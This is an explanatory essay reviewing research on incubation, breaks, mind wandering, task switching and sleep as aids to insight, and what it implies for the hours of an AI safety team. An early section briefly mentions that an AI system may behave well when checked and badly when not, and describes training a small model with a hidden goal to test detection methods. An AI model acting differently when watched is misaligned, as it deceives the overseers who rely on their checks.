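# Rest, Incubation and Working Hours in Research Breakthroughs, and What They Imply for AI Safety Teams

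## What is being asked and what kinds of evidence exist

Psychologists, sleep scientists and economists have studied whether people solve hard problems sooner when they take breaks, sleep enough and limit their hours, or whether more time at the desk simply produces more results. Their findings are relevant to, for example, an artificial intelligence (AI) safety team with a hard problem, no solution, and a deadline in three weeks. Its members can work longer days, put the problem aside for an afternoon or a weekend, or at least avoid cutting their sleep. Extra hours may yield little if tired people keep repeating an approach that fails, but if rest doesn't help solve the problem, time off only leaves them less time to work on it.

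The question may have no single answer because it covers such different time scales. A walk after lunch, a night's sleep, a sixty-hour week, two months of forced overtime and several years of strain affect a person in different ways. One can consistently believe that working long weeks is worthwhile but cutting sleep to do so is not.

### The work of a safety team

AI alignment research is the study of how to build AI systems that pursue the aims their designers and users intend, and of how to find out whether a given system does. This is difficult partly because a system may behave well when people are checking it and badly when they are not. Some people in the field also expect very powerful systems soon, so they feel they have little time.

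Teams that do this work, or the wider safety work around it, work on at least three kinds of task. One is conceptual research, where the main difficulty is finding the right way to frame a problem rather than carrying out known steps. For example, a researcher might try to define what it would mean for an AI system to be honest about matters that no human can check. Nobody can schedule this work because nobody knows what the steps are.

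Experiments and engineering are more predictable. A colleague trains a small model to have a hidden goal, then tests whether a detection method finds the goal. She knows most of the steps in advance and spends much of her week writing code, fixing it and waiting for results.

Another kind of work is testing a model before its release. For example, testers might have until Thursday to establish whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. Someone outside the team has usually chosen the release date, and if a tired tester misses a fault, the model reaches the public with that fault.

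One person may do all these kinds of work in a single week, but evidence about one kind may not apply to another. Stories of sudden discovery are about conceptual research, for example, while studies of attention and error matter most for release testing, which doesn't aim at sudden insight.

### Poincaré's omnibus and Wallas's four stages

The best-known story of discovery during a break comes from the French mathematician Henri Poincaré, who told it in a 1908 lecture in Paris. MacTutor's *Jules Henri Poincaré* describes the lecture as one of two very significant sources on how he thought. The story concerns what he called Fuchsian functions, which greatly extended a family of functions that mathematicians already knew. They were part of a body of work that Gray (2010), in *Poincaré and complex function theory*, dates to 1880–1881 and credits with the first use of non-Euclidean geometry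 (geometry without Euclid's rule about parallel lines) outside pure geometry.

Poincaré had spent fifteen days trying to prove that no such functions could exist, working at his table for an hour or two each day without success. One evening he drank black coffee and could not sleep, and by morning he had established that a class of them did exist. Soon afterwards he left Caen on a geological excursion, and the travel made him forget his mathematical work. As he stepped onto an omnibus at Coutances, he realized that the transformations he had used to define his functions were identical with those of non-Euclidean geometry. He felt perfectly certain, but did not check the result until he got home. Two more ideas came to him the same way, one while he was walking along a bluff by the sea and the other in the street during his military service.

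Poincaré thought it more probable that his mind had gone on working on the problem unconsciously while he rested than that rest had merely refreshed him. He thought days of apparently fruitless effort had to come before this unconscious work, and conscious checking had to follow it. The checking was necessary because the feeling of certainty sometimes deceived him, especially about ideas that came to him in bed when he was half asleep.

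The English social psychologist Graham Wallas made a general scheme out of such accounts in 1926. Wallas, in *The Art of Thought*, distinguished four stages:

1. Preparation, the deliberate work in which the thinker investigates the problem "in all directions".
2. Incubation, the period in which the thinker has set the unsolved problem aside and is not consciously thinking about it.
3. Illumination, the arrival of the "happy idea", together with the mental events just before it. Psychologists now usually speak of insight, the sudden discovery of a solution or a hidden rule, often after being stuck.
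4. Verification, in which the thinker tests the idea and gives it an exact form.

*Remembering the Stages, Forgetting the Person* (2026) says that Wallas's scheme is still widely cited a hundred years later but poorly understood. The long extracts in The Marginalian's *The Art of Thought* (2013) include two of his own qualifications. He thought that the stages constantly overlap, so that a person may incubate one problem while preparing a second and verifying a third. He also thought that a person could incubate a problem either by relaxing or by working on something else, and that the second was often better because it saves time. So a team that accepts everything Wallas wrote about incubation has a reason to switch problems, but not necessarily to stop working.

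### Why the stories prove little

To find out whether leaving his desk caused Poincaré's idea on the omnibus, we would have to count the trips on which he had no ideas and the ideas he had at his desk. Nobody kept either count, and people tell stories only about the trips that ended in a theorem.

Poincaré wrote that he sat at his table for an hour or two a day during those first fifteen days. If he was awake for sixteen hours a day, and a good idea was equally likely to come in any of them, about nine in ten of his ideas would have come away from the table even if rest did nothing to help. He also wrote that his first breakthrough came during a night when he drank coffee and lost sleep, which points against a benefit from rest.

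Relying on memory is a further problem. Gilhooly (2016), in *Incubation and Intuition in Creative Problem Solving*, points out that Poincaré was describing events nearly thirty years old. He was still an active mathematician and could have used more recent examples. A sudden idea, like the one he had while stepping onto an omnibus, is also easier to remember than one that develops slowly. Gilhooly also lists three famous stories that proved false: that Coleridge composed *Kubla Khan* in a dream, that Mozart received whole compositions without error, and that the chemist Kekulé dreamed the ring structure of benzene.

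*What Should Be the Roles of Conscious States and Brain States* quotes the psychologists Ericsson and Simon, who held that a critical reading of Poincaré gives no evidence of unconscious processing and no reason to think he favoured that explanation himself. The second claim is hard to accept, since Poincaré called the role of unconscious work incontestable. But he could have been sincere and still wrong about the cause. Wallas's stages have the same weakness because they also rest on introspective reports. Stokes (2007) traces the stages largely to the reports of the scientist Hermann von Helmholtz, and Gilhooly to those of Poincaré.

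### Kinds of evidence

Laboratory experiments provide the comparison that the stories lack. In the standard design, as Gilhooly describes it, participants work on a problem for a fixed time, do something else for a fixed time, and then return to the problem. A control group works for the same total time without a break. The problem may be a puzzle with one answer, such as finding the word that goes with *cottage*, *blue* and *mouse* (*cheese*). Or it may be a divergent task, which asks for many different ideas, such as unusual uses for a brick. If the experimenters assign people to the groups at random and the group with the break does better, the break helped, but this result doesn't show why. The review article *Creativity* mentions relaxation and the forgetting of misleading ideas as explanations that don't require unconscious work.

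This standard design can show that a break improves the work done around it, but not whether taking the break is better than working through it. Suppose one group works for ten minutes, breaks for ten and works for ten more, while the control group works for twenty minutes straight. Both groups work equally long, but the group with the break takes thirty minutes in total. A team with a fixed deadline would want to know how that group compares with people who worked for all thirty.

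Sleep researchers also run experiments. They may keep volunteers awake all night and test them the next day, or set a problem and compare people who then sleep with people who stay awake for as many hours. They can use electrodes on the scalp to tell which stage of sleep a person reached. These experiments give good evidence about cause, but a whole night without sleep is a much greater loss than the hour or two people lose in an ordinary busy week. People who sleep overnight also take the test at a different time of day from people who stay awake through the daytime.

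To study real work over months, economists compare the hours people worked with records of what they produced. But nobody assigns the hours at random. A researcher who is close to a result may stay late because the work is going well, in which case long hours and discoveries would appear together even if the extra hours contributed nothing. Some kinds of progress, such as a better way of framing a problem, are also hard to count.

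Surveys reach far more people and are the usual way to learn how common long hours and burnout are. Burnout is exhaustion, mental distance from one's work and reduced effectiveness caused by chronic work stress. A survey taken once cannot establish whether the long hours or the exhaustion came first, and it misses people who have already quit.

Diary studies avoid some of these problems. Researchers ask the same people to record each day how long they slept, how long they worked and what ideas they had. They can then compare a person's good days with that same person's bad days, so lasting differences between people don't affect the comparison. People write the entries while their memories are fresh, and they include the days when nothing happened, which Poincaré's account leaves out. But diary studies are not experiments, so a link between sleep and ideas can have another cause, such as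 a sick child who disrupts both the night's sleep and the next day's thinking.

### How to read an effect size

Experimenters often report their results as an effect size d, the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of individual scores:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / s

Here M₁ and M₂ are the two averages, and s is the standard deviation, the usual measure of how much individuals vary around their group's average. If people who took a break average 53 points on a test, people who worked straight through average 50, and s is 10 points, then d is 0.3. Lakens (2013) explains in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* that dividing by s lets researchers compare studies that used different tests and scales.

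Lakens also describes a more intuitive reading, the chance that a random person from the better group scores higher than a random person from the other group. In the example, the gap between two such people averages 3 points, but it varies more than single scores do, with a standard deviation of √2 × 10, or about 14 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, this chance is Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. The simulation study *Not normal* gives the same conversion. At d = 0.3 the chance is about 58%, against 50% if the break made no difference. It is 64% at d = 0.5 and 71% at d = 0.8.

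An effect size of 0.3 is realistic for this subject, because Gilhooly gives 0.29 as the average across the 117 studies in the review *Does incubation enhance problem solving?* (2009). That is modest by the common labels, under which 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Lakens calls those labels arbitrary and notes that a reliable fall in suicides would matter even at d = 0.1.

A small average effect could matter for breakthroughs because they lie far above the average. If results followed a bell curve and rest raised all of them by 0.3 standard deviations, the share more than three standard deviations above the old average would rise from about 13 in 10,000 to about 35 in 10,000. Research output may not follow a bell curve, so this is not a forecast, but it is a reason not to dismiss small effects without examining them.

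Values of d from different designs may not be directly comparable. Researchers who test the same people twice, for example rested and tired, sometimes divide the average difference by the spread of the individual changes instead of the spread of the scores. If the two sets of scores correlate at 0.8, the same 3-point difference then gives a d of about 0.47.

### The distance from puzzles to research

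The main gap in the evidence is between laboratory puzzles, which take minutes or less and have known answers, and research problems, which take months and may have none. In one study of three-word puzzles like the one above, which *The Penny Drops* cites, participants reported 218 solutions by insight, and 171 of these came almost at once, in 7.1 seconds on average. Solving a puzzle that quickly is different from what happened to Poincaré over several weeks.

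Puzzles and research problems differ in more than length. A person solving a puzzle knows that somebody has already solved it, so persistence makes sense. Poincaré spent his fifteen days trying to prove a claim that was false. An alignment researcher may likewise be working on a question that has no answer as posed, and must also decide whether to drop it. Experimenters can score a puzzle solution immediately, while colleagues may need years to judge whether a new framing of a research problem was good.

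Laboratory experiments compare people who take a break with people who take none, but researchers who spend months on a problem already leave it for meals, nights and most weekends, and perhaps for other projects. They therefore have many opportunities for incubation before a manager adds more. A safety team needs to know whether further time away would help, and an experiment that compares ten minutes off with none cannot settle that. Such an experiment could overstate the benefit of an extra break, which may add nothing to what a night's sleep already provides. It could also understate the benefit, because a researcher with months of preparation may gain far more from stepping back than someone who has spent a few minutes on a word puzzle.

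## Experiments on setting a problem aside

Most of what psychologists know about short breaks comes from one kind of experiment, in which everyone works on a problem for the same number of minutes but only some people take a break partway through. On average, those who take the break do a little better. How useful this finding is to someone with a deadline depends on the details of the experiment's design.

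### The equal-time rule

Because the control group simply finishes earlier, these experiments show the value of a gap, not of replacing an hour of work with an hour of rest. Suppose P(t) is the chance of solving a problem in t minutes of unbroken work, and b is the amount that a gap of g minutes adds to that chance. The standard experiment estimates b. A person with a fixed deadline who takes the gap loses g minutes of work, so the gap is worth taking only if

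b > P(t + g) − P(t)

For example, suppose 40% of people solve a puzzle in twenty minutes of continuous work, and 50% solve it in twenty minutes of work with a ten-minute break in the middle. The break was a mistake if 55% would have solved it by working for all thirty minutes. But if most of those who fail in twenty minutes are stuck, so that only 43% would have solved it in thirty, the break was a good idea. The same measured benefit can therefore justify a break for someone who is stuck but not for someone who is making progress.

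If a person fills the gap with other work that needs doing anyway, they lose no working time, and the equal-time experiment is the right comparison. In many of these experiments the "break" was a second task, so much of the evidence for incubation is evidence for changing tasks.

### How large the benefit is

The average of 0.29 quoted earlier comes from Sio and Ormerod's review *Does incubation enhance problem solving?*, which combined 117 comparisons with 3,606 participants in total. The effects ranged from d = −0.71, where people did clearly worse with a break, to d = 4.07, with a median of 0.26. Because the median is close to the average, a few extreme results can't account for most of the average effect.

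The median study had only 25 participants, which is far too few to detect an effect of this size. With 12 people in one group and 13 in the other, the standard error of d (the typical distance between a study's result and the truth) is about

√(1/12 + 1/13) ≈ 0.40

By the usual convention, a result counts as statistically significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect is 0.3, the chance of that is roughly

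Φ(0.3/0.40 − 1.96) = Φ(−1.21) ≈ 11%

So about nine in ten such studies would miss a real benefit of 0.3. Experimenters would need about 350 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Some researchers found incubation effects and others did not, as we would expect with samples this small. A single small study that found nothing is very weak evidence against these effects.

Chance also explains much of the range. If the true effect were 0.29 everywhere, about one in 160 studies of this size would still produce −0.71 or lower, so one such result among 117 is unremarkable. The result of 4.07 is more than nine standard errors above the average and must have some other explanation, such as an unusual task or a measurement error.

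Small studies are especially prone to publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to publish successes and leave failures unpublished. A study of 25 people reaches significance only if the observed d is about 0.8 or more, nearly three times the likely true effect. Journals clearly didn't publish only such studies, or the median would be far above 0.26. But even a mild bias would matter. If the true effect were 0.2, and researchers left unpublished half of the studies in which the break group did worse, the published average would be about 0.28. The real benefit of a break could easily be a third smaller than the reviews suggest.

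Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration of impact of incubation on creativity*, combined 195 effects from 52 studies and found a somewhat larger average, d = 0.393, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.253 to 0.533. At that size, a random person who took a break would outscore a random person who did not about 61% of the time. The interval includes the other review's average of 0.29, so the two results are compatible. However, both reviews draw on the same field, so their agreement does not rule out a bias that affects the whole field.

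Both reviews looked for conditions that change the size of the effect. Sio and Ormerod found a larger benefit after longer preparation, which fits Poincaré's belief that days of effort had to come first. Divergent tasks benefited more than word or visual puzzles that require an insight. Demanding activities during the break reduced the benefit. To their surprise, an easy activity helped more than rest with word puzzles. Liu and colleagues, however, found that the mental demand of the activity made no difference.

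These patterns are weaker evidence than the overall average, because they come from comparing different studies. Researchers who allowed longer preparation may also have chosen harder problems or recruited more motivated people. A manager can't use these experiments to decide whether to interrupt someone after an hour or after a week, because the preparation in them lasted minutes.

### Why a gap might help

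Psychologists have proposed several explanations, and more than one could be correct. The explanations lead to different predictions and different advice about when to stop and what to do next.

| Explanation | What happens during the break | What we should then observe |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery from fatigue | People regain energy | Rest helps most, and new problems benefit as much as old ones |
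| Covert conscious work | People keep thinking about the problem when they are supposed to be doing something else | They do worse at the other task |
| Forgetting of fixation | A wrong approach fades from memory | Breaks help most after misleading hints, and longer breaks help more |
| Spreading activation | Outside awareness, the problem goes on activating related ideas in memory until a remote one comes within reach | A break helps even before any work on the problem, and a similar task during the break gets in the way |
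| Restructuring | People let go of one way of seeing the problem and return to it with another | Breaks help most with problems that need a new representation |

Covert conscious work is the least mysterious of these explanations, since people would simply have kept working on the problem during the break. Gilhooly and his colleagues tested it by giving some people a task during the break and others the same task on its own. If the first group had been thinking about the original problem, they should have done worse on the task. They did no worse at either anagrams or mentally rotating shapes, and in one experiment they did significantly better. Gilhooly concludes that we can safely rule this explanation out. That seems right for laboratory breaks filled with a task, but a researcher on a walk is free to think about her problem, and some of the ideas she has on walks may come from ordinary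 deliberate thought.

A word puzzle can easily produce fixation. The word that goes with *stick*, *maker* and *point* is *match*, but many people first think of *pin*, which fits two of the three. Each time they return to *pin*, it comes to mind more easily, which makes *match* harder to find.

Smith and Blankenship (1989), in *Incubation effects*, tested whether breaks work by making people forget. They used rebuses, puzzles in which the arrangement of words or pictures represents a phrase, such as "you just me" for "just between you and me". They added misleading clues to some puzzles to cause fixation. In four experiments, people did better when they returned after a delay than when they worked continuously, and the groups that improved most had also forgotten more. Gilhooly describes the same pattern with word problems. After a break, people tried to recall the clue and find the solution.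 Those who had forgotten a misleading clue were more likely to solve the problem, and people forgot more after longer breaks.

This is good evidence that forgetting can help, but the experimenters had planted the wrong idea a few minutes earlier. A researcher's wrong idea may come from her training or from a framework that all her colleagues share, and an afternoon off is unlikely to make her forget it. Liu and colleagues also report that a break had a stronger effect when the clues were misleading. But they describe this effect as "more negative" while interpreting it as a benefit, so their result adds little support.

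Forgetting a wrong approach can't be the whole explanation, because breaks also seem to help people who haven't had time to develop one. In what Gilhooly calls immediate incubation, people read the instructions and then do something else before they start work. In one of his experiments, people who took this early break found more uses for everyday objects, and more novel ones, than people who took a break halfway through, and both groups did better than people who took no break. He also cites a review of 92 studies of decisions in which immediate breaks had an average benefit of 0.224, on a scale almost the same as d. He takes these results as support for unconscious work, which psychologists now usually describe as spreading activation.

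Another test is to vary what people do during the break. A task similar to the problem should help more if breaks work by interfering with people's memory of a wrong approach, but less if the mind is still working on the problem, because the task would compete with that work. Gilhooly and his colleagues found that verbal tasks during the break helped more with spatial problems, and spatial tasks more with verbal problems, which is consistent with unconscious work on the problem. This suggests that someone who has spent the morning writing an argument would benefit more from a different kind of activity than from working on another argument.

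Restructuring is the explanation closest to conceptual research. Segal, whose work Gilhooly reviews, used a puzzle that requires it. A parallelogram lies across a square, and the solver has to find the sum of their areas. The puzzle becomes easy when the solver sees the figure as two right-angled triangles instead, which slide together into a rectangle.

Segal let people work until they felt they had reached an impasse. He then gave some of them a break of either four or twelve minutes, with either a crossword or some newspapers to look through. The break helped, but neither its length nor its content made a difference. Segal inferred that turning attention away from the problem is enough to allow a fresh start. If he is right, someone who is stuck may need only a few minutes away, not an afternoon off. But Sio and Ormerod found that breaks helped less with insight puzzles, which look most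 like a search for a new framing, than with divergent tasks.

### The dispute about mind wandering

People often say that a good break lets the mind wander, as a shower or a walk does. The best-known evidence for this is *Inspired by Distraction* (Baird, Smallwood and colleagues, 2012), in which 145 students listed unusual uses for two everyday objects, with two minutes for each. One group then continued without a break. The other three had a twelve-minute break, which one group spent sitting quietly, one on an easy task and one on a demanding task.

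In the easy task, digits appeared on a screen one after another, and now and then the student had to judge whether a coloured digit was odd or even. In the demanding task, the student had to judge the previous digit instead, which meant holding each digit in mind. Afterwards everyone listed uses for the original two objects and for two new ones. The researchers gave points for uses that nobody else had listed.

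The students who had done the easy task improved significantly more on the original objects than each of the other groups. Those who rested or did the demanding task did not improve significantly more than those who had no break, so the experiment does not show that people should rest.

There were no significant differences on the new objects. This counts against recovery from fatigue as the explanation, because refreshed students should have done better on those too. But the students had worked for only four minutes before the break, which hardly anyone finds tiring, so the experiment provides little evidence about the value of rest at the end of a long day.

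The researchers attributed the easy task's advantage to mind wandering because students reported more of it during that task (2.47 on a five-point scale) than during the demanding one (2.15). Students did not report thinking more about the objects. This evidence is indirect because the two tasks also differed in other ways. With only about 36 people per group, the experiment had about a one-in-four chance of detecting a true difference of 0.3 between any two groups. It could therefore have missed a real benefit of rest, and it probably overestimated the significant advantage of the easy task.

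In *What are the benefits of mind wandering to creativity?* (2024), Murray, Liang and colleagues tried to reproduce the result in two studies with 443 people in total. This was a conceptual replication, a test of the same idea with somewhat different methods. They registered their sample sizes and main measures in advance, which limited their freedom to search for a favourable result. They interrupted participants during the task to ask what they were thinking about, rather than asking at the end how much their minds had wandered. Three raters who didn't know the participants' conditions scored the ideas from 1 to 5.

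The 186 participants in the first study knew that a creativity task was coming but had not yet worked on it, so they had nothing to set aside. The researchers acknowledge this weakness. The second study, with 257 people, followed the original more closely. Participants listed uses for a marble or a balloon, spent twelve minutes on an easy or a demanding digit task, and then listed uses for the same object and a new one.

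The easy task did make people's minds wander more. In the second study, people doing it were thinking about something else at 44% of the interruptions, compared with 13% for those doing the demanding task. Yet their later ideas about the original object were no better, scoring 2.48 compared with 2.51 (d of about −0.05). With groups of this size, the true effect is probably between −0.3 and 0.2. People whose minds wandered more did not improve more either. Murray and colleagues also cite earlier work by Smeekens and Kane and by Steindorf and colleagues that found no link between mind wandering and later creativity.

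These results are a serious problem for the mind-wandering explanation, but they don't show that breaks are useless, because Murray's studies compared two kinds of break and had no group without one. *Propensity or diversity?* (Teng and Lien, 2022) compared people who did an easy digit task, people who practised focused breathing and people who had no break. *The Role of Mind Wandering During Incubation* (Du, Gordon and Tolmie, 2025) reports that the digit task produced no incubation effect on unusual uses in that study, and that the breathing group did better than the digit group. This is a more direct failure to replicate the 2012 result than Murray's, because it concerns the benefit of the easy task itself.

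Du and colleagues tested 85 people from a Chinese university and a food company. The participants worked on unusual uses and on three-word puzzles, with about fifteen minutes of an easy task in the middle of each. Mind wandering had no detectable relation to improvement on unusual uses. On the word puzzles, people who knowingly let their minds wander improved more, with a correlation of 0.39, but only on the easiest of the puzzles they had already seen. There were only two such puzzles, and the researchers tested many correlations, so this one may be due to chance. Scores generally rose after the break, but no group worked straight through, so we can't separate the effect of the break from the effect of practice.

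Some evidence supports the other side. *Mind wandering simultaneously prolongs reactions and promotes creative incubation* (2017), by Leszczynski and colleagues, reports three experiments that link mind wandering to better performance on three-word puzzles. The link is a correlation, though, and Du and colleagues point out that the puzzles after the break were new, so the participants could not have been incubating them.

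Murray and colleagues think the prediction may have failed because of the usual definition of mind wandering. It covers any thought unrelated to the task, including worry about tomorrow's exam, but they suggest that only freely moving thought is likely to help. This is plausible and would explain why an anxious walk may be no use, but it is an after-the-fact explanation and needs its own test. For now, there is fair evidence that setting a problem aside helps, but little reliable evidence that mind wandering is the cause. Someone who spends the break on other useful work need not worry about wasting it.

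### Switching between two problems

If a break can consist of other work, a person with two hard problems could use each as a break from the other. Lu and colleagues tested this in 2017 by giving people two creative tasks and a fixed total time. One group had to alternate continually between the tasks, a second switched once, halfway through, and a third switched whenever they liked.

The people who had to alternate did best, both on tasks with many possible answers and on puzzles with one. The researchers attribute this partly to reduced fixation. A later team repeated the experiment and got the same result. FORRT's *"Switching On" creativity*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the replication as successful.

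This experiment comes closer than the standard design to the choice a busy person faces. All the groups had the same total time, and none spent any of it resting. It therefore avoids the main limitation of the equal-time rule, at least for people who have two problems to solve.

The group that switched at will did worse than the group with no choice. In further studies by Lu and colleagues, very few people chose continual switching when they could. A person fixed on a wrong idea may feel that she is making progress, and she may repeat the idea many times before she feels stuck. Segal's participants did benefit from a break that came when they felt stuck, so waiting for that feeling can help. But the feeling may come late, and a timer or a colleague might be a better guide to when to take a break.

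The experiments support alternating between problems, but they don't show how often researchers should switch. People can go back to listing uses for a brick within seconds, but a researcher who returns to a half-finished proof may need half an hour to remember what she was doing. If she switched every few minutes, she would never get past that stage. Half a day on each problem may be a sensible guess.

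### Experts and problems that last for days

The participants in these mind-wandering experiments were students, online workers and company staff working on problems that were not their own. None of the experiments described here followed experts who put aside a problem from their own field and took it up again days later. Murray and colleagues similarly suggest that breakthroughs on problems that matter to a person may take hours, days or weeks, and that researchers should study those instead of fifteen-minute tasks. The nearest evidence comes from diaries. Gable and colleagues (2019) found that professional physicists' and writers' ideas were more often connected with overcoming an impasse when they came during mind wandering.

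The effect could be larger in experts because they have far more knowledge for a problem to activate and spend far longer preparing, and longer preparation was associated with larger benefits in Sio and Ormerod's review. But experts' wrong assumptions are also older and better established, which could make the effect smaller, since these assumptions may survive a break long enough for a student to forget a misleading clue. A break of a day or more also includes a night's sleep, which may have its own effects.

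An experiment on this would be slow but not especially difficult. Researchers who each have two projects could agree to be randomly assigned to switch between them either every day or every two weeks, with equal hours on each project. Colleagues who don't know the schedule could then judge the progress. A safety team could run a small version itself, but with a dozen people it would have the same problem as the studies of 25 and would probably miss any benefit.

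## Sleep and sudden insight

A night's sleep might help with an unsolved problem more than the same number of hours awake. *Insights into sleep's role for insight* (Verleger, Rose and colleagues, 2013) describes a theory of why. In this theory, the brain first stores new experiences temporarily in the hippocampus, then transfers them to the cortex for long-term storage during periods of inactivity such as sleep. If this transfer also reorganizes the memories, a person may return to a problem with its parts connected differently in memory.

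Different researchers have credited each of the four stages of sleep with producing insight. N1 is the lightest stage, in which a person drifts off. N2 is deeper, and slow-wave sleep is the deepest. REM sleep, named after its rapid eye movements, has the most vivid dreams.

### The number reduction task

Much of the evidence comes from the number reduction task, a tedious exercise with a hidden shortcut. On each trial, a person uses two rules to reduce a string of eight digits, all of them 1, 4 or 9, to one final digit. Two identical digits give the same digit, so 4 and 4 give 4. Two different digits give the remaining one, so 1 and 4 give 9. The person applies the rules to the first two digits, then to that answer and the third digit, and so on to the end. The steps for the string 1 1 4 4 9 4 9 4 are as follows.

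| Step | Digits compared | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 and 4 | 9 |
| 3 | 9 and 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 and 9 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 and 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 and 9 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 and 4 | 9 |

The last three answers (4, 1, 9) are the previous three (9, 1, 4) in reverse, so the final answer is the same as the second. The digits change from trial to trial, but the experimenters build every string to have this property. Someone who notices it can stop after two steps instead of seven. Participants know they may press "Enter" as soon as they have the final answer, but nobody tells them there is a pattern.

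Wagner, Gais and colleagues (2004), in *Sleep inspires insight*, used this task to test whether sleep helps. Participants did 90 trials, waited eight hours and then did up to 300 more. Verleger and colleagues, who include Wagner, give the counts. The shortcut was found by 13 of the 22 people who slept through the night (59%), 5 of the 22 who stayed awake all night (23%) and 5 of the 22 who spent an ordinary day awake (23%). Two more groups of 20 did all the trials without a break, one in the evening and one in the morning after a night's sleep. Five people in each group found the shortcut (25%).

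These control groups rule out several other explanations for the sleepers' advantage. It did not come from being fresh, because the people who worked straight through in the morning had also just slept. Nor did it come only from exhaustion in the group that stayed up all night, because people who had been awake for an ordinary day did no better than those who had stayed up all night. A break alone was not enough, since eight hours awake did not raise the success rate.

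The size of the benefit is much less certain. The sleepers' success rate was 36 percentage points higher than that of the two waking groups combined, but the sample was so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 12 to 60 points.

Researchers can also use the task to detect learning that a person is unaware of, because some people who cannot state the rule start to give the predictable answers faster than the unpredictable ones. In a later experiment, Verleger and colleagues found that sleep helped people who had shown this implicit learning before they went to bed, and they linked the benefit to slow-wave sleep. That would fit the idea that sleep turns a half-learned pattern into conscious knowledge. However, Yordanova, Kolev and colleagues (2010) point out in *Differential Associations of Early- and Late-Night Sleep with Functional Brain States* that half of the people who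 found the rule after sleeping in that experiment had shown no implicit learning beforehand.

Later results with the same task have been weaker. *Sleep Does Not Promote Solving Classical Insight Problems and Magic Tricks* (Schönauer, Brodt and colleagues, 2018) mentions one team that found the benefit in young adults but not in older ones, and another study by Wagner and his colleagues in which the success rate after sleep was not as high. None of these teams reported precautions against experimenters unintentionally giving hints to the participants they expected to succeed.

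Vickrey and Lerner (2023), in *Overnight exposure to pink noise could jeopardize sleep-dependent insight and pattern detection*, gave the task to 72 students, with twelve hours between sessions. Afterwards, 4 of the 22 who had slept in quiet (18%) could describe the shortcut, compared with none of the 25 who had stayed awake and 1 of the 25 who had slept with pink noise, a steady hiss in which low frequencies are strongest. The success rate after quiet sleep was lower than the rate among participants in the 2004 experiment who had not slept.

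Vickrey and Lerner describe the difference between quiet sleep and waking as only a trend, with a one-tailed p-value of 0.09. Their published counts imply a smaller value: if sleep made no difference, the chance that all four successful students would come from the sleep group is about 4%. But one successful student in the waking group would have raised this figure to about 14%, so the result is fragile on either calculation. Some students also used the shortcut without being able to describe it. When the researchers included them, the counts were 8 of 22 after quiet sleep and 4 of 25 after waking, which was not a significant difference.

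### Two nap studies with opposite results

A nap takes far less time than a night's sleep, so any benefit from napping would be easier to use during a working day. In *Sleep onset is a creative sweet spot*, Lacaux, Andrillon and colleagues (2021) focused on N1, the sleep-onset stage, which most researchers had ignored. They cite an earlier experiment in which more than twice as many people discovered a hidden rule after ten minutes of quiet rest in a dim room as after ten minutes of activity. They suspected that some of the resting participants had briefly drifted into N1.

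In an earlier study, participants could nap between two sessions of the number reduction task. Löwe, Petzka and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce its results with a different task in *N2 sleep promotes the occurrence of 'aha' moments*. In both studies, participants rested in a chair while holding a light plastic cup in one hand. As a person passes into N2 sleep, the muscles relax and the cup is likely to fall, which wakes the sleeper.

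In Löwe and colleagues' task, people saw clouds of moving dots, either orange or purple, and learned by trial and error which of two keys to press. At first only the direction of movement mattered, and on the hardest trials the movement was almost impossible to see. Shortly before the nap, the colour of the dots also began to match the correct key, but participants were not told. Anyone who noticed could suddenly answer the hardest trials easily, so the researchers treated a high final score on those trials as the sign of insight.

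The table shows the share of people in each study who found the hidden rule after a nap.

| State reached during the nap | Number reduction task (2021) | Moving dots (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Awake throughout | 30% | 56% (10 of 18) |
| N1 but no deeper | 83% | 64% (14 of 22) |
| N2 | 14% | 86% (24 of 28) |

Löwe and colleagues' main preregistered hypothesis was that N1 would produce more insight than either waking or N2, as it had in 2021. Instead, N2 produced the most insight, and N1 was not significantly better than staying awake (p = 0.75).

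The researchers found the advantage of N2 over waking (p = 0.038) in an exploratory comparison after their main prediction had failed. Three groups give three pairs to compare, and a common correction for this would require a p-value below about 0.017. The result is therefore a reason to run another experiment but does not establish that N2 helps.

Neither team could assign people to a sleep stage. Both gave everyone the same conditions for rest, then grouped people by the stage their brain activity showed they had reached. People who reach N2 within twenty minutes in a laboratory may differ from those who stay awake in ways that also affect their performance on the task. They may be calmer or less frustrated by the first session. Löwe and colleagues had also asked everyone to sleep 30% less the night before. Their three groups did equally well on a test of alertness, so a difference in sleepiness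 is a less likely explanation, but there could be others.

They also compared all their participants with people who had no rest period. Of the 68 people they analysed, 48 (71%) found the rule after the rest period, compared with 49 of 99 (49.5%) in the group without one. But that group came from an earlier study with closely related procedures, so people were not randomly assigned to rest or no rest. Participants who stayed awake during the rest period did only slightly better than the group without one.

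Löwe and colleagues say it is unclear why their results differ from those of 2021. Their hidden rule was simpler and appeared only late in the first session, while the number task has its rule from the start. The pink noise study gives N1 some support, because students who spent longer in N1 were more likely to find the shortcut. But only five of the students who slept could describe the shortcut, which is too few for a reliable estimate. There is no good reason yet to try to wake up before N2, based on the 2021 study, or to try to reach it, based on the 2025 study.

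### Puzzles on which sleep made no difference

Finding a pattern in a repetitive task is quite different from finding a new way to frame a problem, and Schönauer and colleagues chose tasks closer to the second. One was to correct the equation VIII = VI − II, written in matchsticks, by moving a single match. The solution is to move a match from the equals sign to the minus sign, which gives VIII − VI = II, but most people try to change the numbers. Participants also tried two other classical puzzles and had to explain ten magic tricks they watched on film.

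The 77 participants tried to solve magic tricks and puzzles, making a short first attempt and a longer second one. Between attempts, some slept for up to three hours in the afternoon and others stayed awake for the same time, while two control groups made both attempts in a row. On the second attempt, people who had slept solved 19% of the magic tricks they had missed the first time, compared with 22% for those who had stayed awake and 20% and 21% for the control groups. Sleep showed no benefit for the puzzles either.

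This result rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect that explained a tenth of the variation in scores (a d of about 0.67). The chance was only 14% for a d of about 0.2, and Schönauer and colleagues calculate that they would have needed more than 750 people to detect an effect that small reliably. The average benefit of waking breaks, a d of about 0.3, is also well below what the experiment could reliably detect.

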